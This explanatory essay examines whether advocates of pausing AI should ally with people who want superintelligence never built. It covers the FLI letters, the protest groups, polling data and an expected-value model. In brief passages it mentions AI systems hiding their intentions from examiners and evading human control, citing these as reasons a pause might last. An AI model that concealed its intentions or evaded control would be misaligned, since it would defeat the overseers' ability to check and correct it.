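# Coalitions between advocates of slowing AI and people who oppose AI permanently

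## Who wants AI slowed and who wants it never built

Since 2023, campaign groups, researchers and politicians in several countries have tried to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence. They disagree about how long the stop should last. Slowdown advocates want AI development slowed or paused but accept, or hope, that people will build advanced AI once it meets certain conditions. Permanent opponents want nobody ever to build a given kind of AI. Members of the two camps often sign the same statements and join the same marches, but it is unclear whether this association helps or hurts slowdown advocates.

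People who oppose AI may oppose different kinds of it. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or video. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most mental work, though campaigners and companies use the term loosely. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers make AI systems by training, an automated process that uses large amounts of data to adjust billions of numerical settings. The most capable systems at any given time are called frontier models. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give a system far smarter than people goals that people could accept. Much of the fear that AI will cause human extinction concerns this problem, which is called alignment.

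### From a six-month pause to open-ended bans

Before 2023, even people who expected AI to be dangerous seldom proposed slowing it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) complained that her colleagues would readily try to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, yet thought it delusional to try to talk enough people out of building a dangerous one. She had heard one objection that the world could hardly go without powerful AI until the sun swallowed the Earth, as if slowing down had to mean stopping forever. Her own idea of slowing down was broader and included slower progress generally, a shift of effort away from risky work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers were confident of their safety. She noted that the halt might be permanent for a system that was unsafe by nature.

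The idea reached the wider public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Fortune (2023) reported. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The central hope, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, was that companies racing each other would use the time to coordinate.

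The letter proposed a six-month pause, but the signatories also wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody could promise that confidence by the autumn, so the second condition could require a longer delay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn of the danger, thought the letter asked for far too little. He argued in TIME that same month for a worldwide moratorium with no end date. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism ran a debate on pausing, which Scott Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for a six-month pause. Companies probably needed longer than that to prepare their next big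 model anyway. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang. And the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to comply.

Participants defended a pause tied to some event. Some wanted to start it just before dangerous AI was developed and maintain it only as long as the West kept its lead over China. Others wanted it to last until governments had set up a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. A few wanted a total stop because they expected advanced AI to fool any regulator, though most participants thought no stop could hold indefinitely, because training gets cheaper every year and will one day be possible on a laptop. A conditional ban is a prohibition meant to end when the world meets stated conditions. Its exit condition is the test AI must pass for the ban to end, together with the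 body that judges whether it has passed.

By 2026 researchers were a small minority of the people asking for limits. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% a negative one. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a data centre, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned its water use. A month later the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both signed a statement against superintelligence, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Street protests stayed small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London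 in February 2026. A protest there the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

### What to stop, and for how long

The same person can support a temporary pause on some kinds of AI and a permanent ban on others. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced legislation for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in March would ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. That ban is also conditional, but it would end when the legislation passed, regardless of what people had learned about safety by then.

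Most of the campaigning groups are young. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of volunteers, in 2023. Stop AI grew out of it in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports PauseAI's account of the split, which is that its leaders would not allow illegal protest. PauseAI's American branch now says it does not work with Stop AI. Such distancing concerns what students of social movements call the radical flank effect, the change for better or worse that a movement's radical groups cause in support for its moderate groups. ControlAI lobbies legislators and holds no demonstrations. Pull the Plug started in Britain in late 2025, led by a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Humans First, an American group with organisers from the left and from the Trump movement, began holding town halls in early 2026.

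| Group | What it wants stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | Until developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
| Stop AI | General-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above; all AI-generated text, images, audio and video | For ever |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | No end date given |
| MIRI | Superintelligence | Until adequate safeguards exist, potentially decades |
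| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence (in 2023, training beyond GPT-4) | Until scientists agree that it is safe (in 2023, at least six months) |
| Pull the Plug | Whatever citizens' assemblies decide | Whatever citizens' assemblies decide |
| Humans First | Particular uses, such as companion chatbots for children without parental consent | Ordinary law, no end date |

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree widely about how long restrictions on AI should last, but they start with nearly the same threshold for which models to restrict. PauseAI (2024) set its threshold at 10¹² parameters (the numerical settings inside a model), 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training, or any capability expected to exceed GPT-4's. Stop AI, in the proposal it was circulating in 2025, also begins at 10²⁵ operations, but it would have governments destroy the models above that limit and then lower the limit to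 10¹². That is ten trillion times lower, and about what a good laptop can do in a second. The proposal compares the lower limit with IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, but its figure for Watson is a speed and the limit is a total, so the group may have misjudged how much it would forbid. PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and promises in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal. By 2025, companies were selling better models than GPT-4, and the headline demand in PauseAI (2025) no longer mentions GPT-4 but asks for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems.

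The two groups also want very different regulators. PauseAI wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve or refuse each large training run. Stop AI wants a new US federal agency whose members must believe that the control problem is impossible to solve. Such an agency could never certify a general system as safe, so Stop AI's ban has no condition under which it would end.

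ControlAI is harder to classify. It asks governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere because, it says, no method exists to contain or control such a system. It does not say what would end the prohibition, but its reason would no longer apply if someone found a method. Its *Campaign Statement* calls many AI systems benign, and on its projects page the group describes advanced AI under human control as one of the greatest opportunities for collective progress. ControlAI therefore does not sound like a permanent opponent, and it may have left out an exit condition because legislators have not asked for one.

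MIRI's researchers have drafted an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence rather than ban it permanently, although the lack of an end date in Yudkowsky's moratorium can make MIRI look like a permanent opponent too. FLI takes a similar position in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which welcomes controllable AI tools but rules out superintelligence until there is a consensus on its safety. Faith groups, unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive organisations ratified the declaration in New Orleans, according to FLI's announcement (Hardin, 2026).

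Pull the Plug declines to answer either question in advance. It tells readers "We're not pulling the plug on AI"; its target is the handful of billionaires who decide how everyone else will live with the technology. *March Against The Machines*, the sign-up page for its London march, asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. An assembly might choose a ban, or heavy use of AI in hospitals. Humans First is similarly open. At a town hall in Manhattan, Spitfire News found organisers promoting a Florida bill on children's chatbots and a pledge for politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies. Even *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in The Dossier, describes the group's stated mission as a voice for ordinary Americans and "human-first" legislation.

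### Why some say never

The most common argument for a permanent ban is that nobody could ever control a system smarter than everyone. Stop AI argues that such a system could cause human extinction if it came to want something incompatible with human life, much as people have wiped out less intelligent species. No experiment can show that it will never want such a thing, so Stop AI concludes that nobody should build it, whatever diseases it might cure. It is true that no experiment can show this, but no experiment can show that an aeroplane will stay safe for ever either, so the lack of proof doesn't justify a ban by itself. The argument depends on the size of the loss, because humanity could not recover from extinction and learn from it as an airline can after a crash.

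Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims on ControlAI's site that people cannot verify systems that rewrite their own code, predict entities more intelligent than themselves, or control what they do not comprehend. But people may be able to control a system they cannot predict. A programmer cannot predict the moves of a chess engine that beats her, but she knows that it will only play chess. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for a system that can act in the whole world and change its own design, which is the kind he wants hard limits on. Remmelt Ellen, who organises training programmes for AI safety researchers, has a different argument that control is impossible. He argues that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would face selection pressure to reshape their surroundings to suit their own parts, in ways that no built-in control could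 fully correct and that people could not survive.

People who hold either view oppose AI permanently because of a prediction. PauseAI says in its proposal that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never permit the training either. A PauseAI member who came to believe Yampolskiy would want the same thing as Stop AI on superintelligence, without any change in values. A convincing proof that superintelligence can be controlled ought to move people the other way.

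Solving alignment would not satisfy people who object to AI on behalf of God or human dignity. Joe Allen of Humans First spent five years on Bannon's *War Room* podcast discussing transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. His book *Dark Aeon* treats that view as a rival religion. If it is wrong to make a superior mind, or to merge people with machines, then building a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction would still be wrong, and perhaps more tempting.

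Other objections concern money, work and art, and they are less likely to lead people to oppose AI permanently. Sanders objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" holding the future of humanity, but public ownership might satisfy someone who shares that concern. On the London march, a picture-book author carried a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She and her friends feared that companies were scraping their work and that machines would crush creativity. Licences and fair payment could settle the scraping but would not remove the fear about creativity. Stop AI tries to accommodate nearly all of these people. Its proposal would let each profession vote to keep an AI tool out, ban AI-generated content entirely, and have governments destroy what already exists. An organiser explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that stopping AI takes many concerned communities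 acting together.

### Why others say not yet

Slowdown advocates mostly want what advanced AI might bring. Most members of PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists, according to its FAQ. Many work in AI development, and many found it painful to accept that AI could be an existential risk. Grace described the hope as "long lives of unabated thriving". She also understood why it makes people impatient, since a delay would matter little to future generations, but someone alive today may die before the benefits arrive.

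Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, and a more than 50% chance that without AI the next hundred years end in catastrophe or serious decline, chiefly through engineered diseases or social decay. He did not conclude that everyone should hurry, because a short, well-chosen pause could reduce the risk from AI without adding much to the risk of going without it. A permanent ban would leave the world facing the full risk of having no AI. These are one blogger's guesses, and the larger figure is the shakier of the two. But anyone who believes something like them has to regard a permanent ban as itself a disaster, whereas Stop AI holds that giving up AI would mean losing some cures but surviving.

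Another, more practical reason is that many alignment researchers want capable models to experiment on, so a halt that is too early or too complete could delay the work that is supposed to end it. To address this, PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes a procedure for approving certain training runs during the pause. In 2023, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence favoured slowing down immediately, slowing down more later, and stopping altogether when the next model could make humans obsolete.

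Advocates differ on when superintelligence would be ready to build. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, wants it to be safe, controllable and "actually desired by the public first", so technical success alone would not end the ban he wants. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, wants a standard like drug approval, in which regulators forbid a medicine until it has passed its trials while companies go on producing others. He concedes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) that superintelligence may never pass. Yudkowsky, in his TIME article, also raises a concern unrelated to human safety. He argues that developers might create conscious minds that ought to have rights and that nobody should own, and would not know it because they understand so little of what goes on inside their systems.

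### People who fit neither camp

Many people belong to neither camp, or to both. Tegmark sorted the AI safety community by whether people want to race to superintelligence, which put PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI in the same group. A reader objected that "never" and "not until it is safe" are different positions. Humans in Control (2026), an American grassroots organisation, campaigns for an international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control". Whether that agreement would last five years or forever depends on whether control is possible, and members can join without an opinion on that. Shaastra reports that the AI Resist List, a database of communities that push back against the big AI companies, includes people who want to reclaim the technology for workers. They reject the present industry more thoroughly than PauseAI does, but they do not want to end AI.

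A group's position can also vary from one text to the next. Stop AI's proposal covers models at GPT-4's level, while Morgan (2026) describes the group's goal as a permanent ban on both AGI and superintelligence. In January 2026, Stop AI's profile on the social network Bluesky mentioned only superintelligence. Under a new leader, Matthew Hall, the group had also begun to talk about issues besides extinction. Anyone negotiating with Stop AI would need to ask which of these demands is current.

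The label "anti-AI" blurs these differences, and PauseAI's supporters resent it. When Transformer used the phrase for a guide to the protest groups in November 2025, one supporter replied that PauseAI was anti-AGI, which was "COMPLETELY different", and the editors added a clarification. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune (2026) that people who want to destroy technology by force are distinct from those who want regulation or a pause. His distinction concerns methods as well as aims, so a peaceful permanent opponent such as Allen does not fit clearly into either group.

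At the London march, the speakers covered extinction, corporate power, jobs and autonomous weapons. Many in the crowd talked about water, and a musician proposed licensing legitimate uses of AI instead of a ban. "We do not agree on everything," Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind, but he thought they all agreed on slowing down. That is roughly the basis of a single-issue coalition, whose members commit only to one shared demand.

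## What the two camps both demand, and where they part

Slowdown advocates and permanent opponents of superintelligence can both sign the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and name two conditions that must hold before governments lift it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the plan must have "strong public buy-in". The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of publication and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected.

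In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Besides Bannon and Hinton, they included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign, though all three had signed the Center's own statement in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark reports in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he offered the new statement to the chief executive of every frontier AI company in the United States, and none signed.

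The signatories gave different reasons, several of which Hardin (2026) collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to learn how to design systems that cannot harm people, in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another AI scientist, denies that the proposal is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thinks that creating superintelligent machines would be immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also calls superintelligence unnecessary. Neither man says outright that such machines should never be built, and Moore also objects that nobody knows how to control them. Still, a proof of safety would not answer the objection that creating them is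 immoral or unnecessary.

### The wording of the Statement

The ban starts at development, so a company could not build a superintelligence and keep it in the laboratory while trying to make it safe. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens with a weaker version, a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely". In a note above the call for a ban, FLI welcomes AI tools that might bring health and prosperity, so people who like the AI they already use can sign too.

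FLI did not explain which training runs would count as developing superintelligence. An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post refused to sign partly for that reason, and also expected a prohibition to push companies or countries into working in secret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) did sign. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that critics who expect no superintelligence for years should expect such a rule not to affect ordinary AI work for years.

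Tegmark left the terms vague on purpose. He argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had worked out a legal definition of "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Permanent opponents can sign because the words "not lifted before" set an earliest date for ending the ban but no latest date. Governments could keep the prohibition indefinitely after both conditions were met without contradicting the Statement. Slowdown advocates naturally read the phrase as "until", and FLI seems to as well, since Hardin's announcement describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable" and has public support.

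The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so they would have to judge the actual builders and their habits as well as what is technically possible. FLI does not say who would decide whether a consensus exists or how broad it must be. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things.

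The second condition could keep the ban in place even after the scientists were satisfied. Suppose that in 2045 nearly every AI researcher agrees that a particular project would be safe. Moore could still call it immoral, a programmer could fear for her job, and a novelist could think that machines degrade writing. If enough people hold any of these objections, public buy-in is missing and the ban stays, even if the objectors disagree with each other and accept the science. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the poll doesn't show what those people would want afterwards.

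One commenter on Tegmark's post would happily have signed the first condition alone. Decades in California had left the commenter distrustful of direct democracy for critical decisions, and the comment listed good things the public had once broadly opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seatbelts and unleaded petrol. Someone replied that buy-in could come through any mechanism that gives humanity a say, not just a referendum, and that people might have valid reasons to refuse superintelligence even if it posed no risk of extinction.

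A reader of Mowshowitz asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less permanently. That goes too far, since the Statement covers only superintelligence. But people usually come to accept a new technology by living with it, which a ban on development would prevent. The public would have to approve superintelligence based on a description of it and what they had learned from weaker AI.

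The conditions did not even win over every moderate. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to "never" as well. That seems likely, but Ball's answer does show that a condition makes people ask who will enforce it and how, questions they can skip if they treat a bare "never" as an expression of feeling.

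### "Don't until safely" and "don't ever"

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark divides the community into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which does not want to race. People in Camp A usually think somebody will build superintelligence anyway and would rather it were their own company or country. Tegmark considered the Statement a convenient way to separate the camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to his post, calls the division counterproductive. A commenter on Tegmark's post was annoyed that he had missed a third position, which is to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

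Camp B contains both slowdown advocates and permanent opponents. One commenter defended grouping them together, arguing that "don't until safely" and "don't ever" prescribe the same actions within any period that people can now influence. Someone replied that some people would probably most like humanity to build superintelligence once it is safe, would next prefer building it whenever and trying to make it safe, and would least like never building it. People with that ranking should not endorse measures that would make it very unlikely that anyone ever builds superintelligence. The person who replied still thought the two groups would mostly recommend the same things for now.

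The defenders of an alliance kept their position. One knew of no specific recommendation on which the groups would differ. Another said that no ban can be guaranteed to last forever because governments can always lift it, and that arguing over five years, twenty years or forever was misguided while extinction was an urgent threat. A third thought the disagreement was moot unless somebody first won a moratorium, and claimed that from PauseAI's perspective it and Stop AI were "currently on exactly the same team". PauseAI's American branch might disagree, since it says it does not work with Stop AI.

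PauseAI and Stop AI have published proposals with different recommendations, and legislators would have to choose between them before a ban began. If slowdown advocates accepted Stop AI's version of the agency to get a moratorium sooner, nobody there would later be willing to approve a training run, because its members would all be convinced that controlling AI is impossible. So the two camps can postpone their disagreement while collecting signatures, but probably not once they are drafting a law.

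### Whether a pause would ever end

Two years earlier, in the debate on pausing that Ben West organised, Matthew Barnett had argued that slowdown advocates might get a much longer halt than they wanted. Barnett, who later co-founded an AI start-up, gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that could cheaply automate nearly all human mental work. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, and did not claim that it would very likely turn into a long one. But he thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good.

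Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default. Many people fear that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, so companies would struggle to prove that a new system was safe, and Barnett doubted that they could do it even in decades. Meanwhile the compute overhang would grow, and governments would become more nervous about ending the pause. Even if the original campaigners asked for a temporary pause, he warned, people who feared for their jobs or simply liked the status quo might hijack it to prolong it. He cited Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out.

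He also argued that such a pause would become harder to enforce over time. He estimated that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if governments made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel the increase within about a decade. Algorithms were improving too, often through small experiments that anyone could run. He concluded that maintaining the pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Extra time would become less valuable for safety research, while the harm from surveillance and from lost medical and economic progress would grow.

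Barnett's two worries partly weaken each other, because a ban that is so hard to enforce is unlikely to last forever. He conceded that he did not find permanent stagnation particularly plausible. Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the discussion that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett was also fairly optimistic about what would happen without a pause, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Readers who expect unrestricted AI to kill everyone will be much more willing to accept the harms he feared from a pause.

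Holly Elmore left a job in animal welfare to campaign for an AI pause and went on to lead PauseAI's American branch. In 2023 she was baffled that people who had recently been resigned to extinction now hesitated to support a pause, the one policy that had given her hope. More than one had told her that if a pause succeeded, "AGI will never get built". She thought it very likely that humanity would eventually build AGI, unless some other catastrophe set civilisation back first.

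Some of her readers agreed that the fear was nonsense. But one pointed out that if AGI needs enormous data centres, governments could treat the chips like illegal firearms and perhaps delay it indefinitely, though probably only after a disaster that everyone had seen. Others worried less that AGI would never arrive than that it would not arrive in their lifetimes. A defender of the pause admitted that it might deny people now alive life-extending medicine, but asked whether they would gamble the whole future of humanity for it, and was told that many people would.

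Elmore's prediction was about humanity in general. It might well hold if only slowdown advocates had campaigned for the ban, but fail if the ban depended on permanent opponents. A slowdown advocate therefore has to weigh how much potential allies would improve the chance of winning a ban against how much they would raise the chance that nobody ever lifts it.

### An illustration with numbers

The following example uses invented numbers and serves only to show how the two chances interact. Let *p* be the chance of winning a ban, and *q* the chance that governments, having imposed it, never lift it. *R* is the value of having no ban, *L* the value of a ban that governments later lift, and *N* the value of a permanent one. Then

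Expected value = (1 − *p*)*R* + *p*[(1 − *q*)*L* + *qN*]

Suppose a slowdown advocate sets *L* at 100 and *N* at 40, and that without the alliance *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2. Permanent opponents bring supporters and energy, which raise *p* to 0.2, but they also raise *q* to 0.7 because they will fight to keep the ban.

| | Without the alliance | With the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no ban | 90% | 80% |
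| Chance of a ban, later lifted | 8% | 6% |
| Chance of a permanent ban | 2% | 14% |
| Expected value if *R* = 10 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Expected value if *R* = 30 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Expected value if *R* = 50 | 53.8 | 51.6 |

At *R* = 30, a ban won alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 on average, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 88 = 35.8. With the alliance, a ban is worth 58 on average, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 58 = 35.6. The two options nearly tie because the alliance doubles the chance of a ban but makes the ban worth less.

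The top half of the table shows where the difference comes from. The alliance moves ten percentage points from "no ban" and two from "later lifted" to "permanent". Moving the two points loses 0.02 × (100 − 40) = 1.2, whatever *R* is. Moving the ten points gains 0.1 × (40 − *R*), which is 3 when *R* is 10, 1 when *R* is 30, and a loss of 1 when *R* is 50. The options break even at *R* = 28. Somebody who expects the race to end in disaster should therefore accept the allies, and somebody who thinks it might turn out tolerably should refuse them, even if the two agree about everything else. Some disputes among slowdown advocates about allies may be about how dangerous the race is.

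The example also complicates the reply under Tegmark's post, which was about people who rank "never" last. An advocate with *R* at 30 prefers a permanent ban to no ban, but the alliance still leaves her slightly worse off because it lowers the chance of the outcome she likes best, a ban that governments later lift. If the alliance raised *q* only to 0.6, that chance would stay at 8%, and she should join, as should anyone else who prefers a permanent ban to none. In the original example, the alliance raises the chance of the outcome permanent opponents want from 2% to 14%, so they could concede something in return and still be better off.

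The model counts only a full ban and gives partial restrictions no value. It assumes that new allies always make a ban more likely, though they might scare off supporters. It also treats *q* as fixed on the day the alliance forms, though slowdown advocates could later leave and campaign to lift the ban. Finally, it assumes that lifting a ban is good and keeping it is a loss. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, lifting the ban would be a terrible mistake, and the allies who prevented it would have helped everyone. A government might also lift the ban too early, or a laboratory might break it in secret, as the OpenAI employee feared, and the result could be as bad as having no ban.

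The model also leaves out time, so a delay of five years counts the same as one of eighty. The length of the delay matters a great deal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On those terms he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objected that counting only existing people settles the answer in advance. The paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had known Bostrom as a leading voice on existential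 risk, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls its position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Someone who shares Bostrom's premises might set *N*, the value of a permanent ban, near 0 instead of 40, since everyone now alive would die without AI's benefits. With *N* at 0, the alliance loses 14 to 17 even when *R* is only 10.

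## How much public support each camp brings

About three in ten American adults think that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another third would allow it only after someone confirms that people can control it and make it safe. These figures come from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran for FLI from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The firm used "superhuman AI" to mean superintelligence.

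Thirty percent said "never". The firm combined them with the 34% who would wait for safety and called all 64% "not bought in". Only 16% were "bought in", meaning they would leave development to normal business or have it go as fast as possible. The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published three days before the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, highlights that 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence, either until it is safe or permanently. People often quote this figure as support for waiting until superintelligence is safe, but nearly half of the 64%, or 30% of all respondents, chose the answer with no condition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* put the 30% figure under its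 headline instead. The majority combines slowdown advocates and permanent opponents, and neither group is a majority on its own.

Slowdown advocates do have the advantage of being in the middle. If people had to vote between two policies and picked the one nearer to their own view, a conditional ban would beat unrestricted development because the 30% who say "never" would vote for it as the stricter option. It would also beat a permanent ban because nearly everyone else would prefer it. So slowdown advocates might get the votes of the 30% without allying with any group that claims to represent them. Such a group could still bring volunteers and publicity, which an opinion survey can't measure.

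Opposition also depends on the kind of AI. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks, only 17% of FLI's respondents said "never", and 40% would wait until it was safe.

The number of people who oppose AI altogether is harder to estimate. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 26.5% agreed while 49.5% disagreed. The researchers had just described AI as including self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. Taken literally, the two surveys imply that more people object to making AI of any kind than want expert-level AI never built. That makes little sense, and the difference is probably because agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than picking "never" from a list. About half of the 26.5%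 agreed only "somewhat", and 7.1% agreed strongly. Only 19.5% opposed research involving AI, so at least 7% of the sample called it wrong to create AI but did not oppose the research. The 7.1% who agreed strongly may be closer to the number with a settled objection to all AI.

### Bans and their alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternatives. In June 2026 the institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time.

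| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres | Data centres with safeguards | 38% | 47% |

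The survey's ban on more powerful AI was explicitly temporary and would end when research proved such systems safe, which is a slowdown advocate's policy. The survey does not measure permanent opposition, because people who wanted superintelligence never built could only choose this ban or something weaker.

If everyone who preferred the ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation, only a third of the ban's supporters (21 of 63) stuck with it when standards were available. The institute interprets the 63% as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than support for prohibition. That is probably right, but the standards were an attractive alternative. They would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. A voter who believed companies could do this had little reason to want a ban, but PauseAI wants a pause because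 it thinks companies can't do it yet.

When the question offered no alternatives, 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. This policy is nearly the same as the ban that got 21% when voters had other options. "Smarter than humans" may sound more remote than "more powerful than today's", and voters could agree with the statement without rejecting another option. Still, a campaigner could cite this survey to claim that four-fifths of voters want a conditional ban, and an opponent could cite it to claim that one-fifth do.

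Support for banning local data centres was firmer. It fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, so about two-thirds of it remained. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but most opponents have other complaints. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. A law on AI safety would address neither complaint. Opponents of local data centres could be steadier allies than supporters of a ban on advanced AI, but their cause is different, and many of them may not object to a data centre somewhere else.

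Quinnipiac's interviewers mentioned no alternative, and their 65% is closer to the AI Policy Institute's 57% than to its 38%. People who are told only about a data centre may imagine an unregulated one.

### Newer polls on "never" and "not yet"

No later poll seems to have repeated FLI's split between people who would never allow superintelligence and people who would wait. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, comes closest. It reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This finding favors slowdown advocates, but people could want AI in general to continue slowly and still want superintelligence never to arrive.

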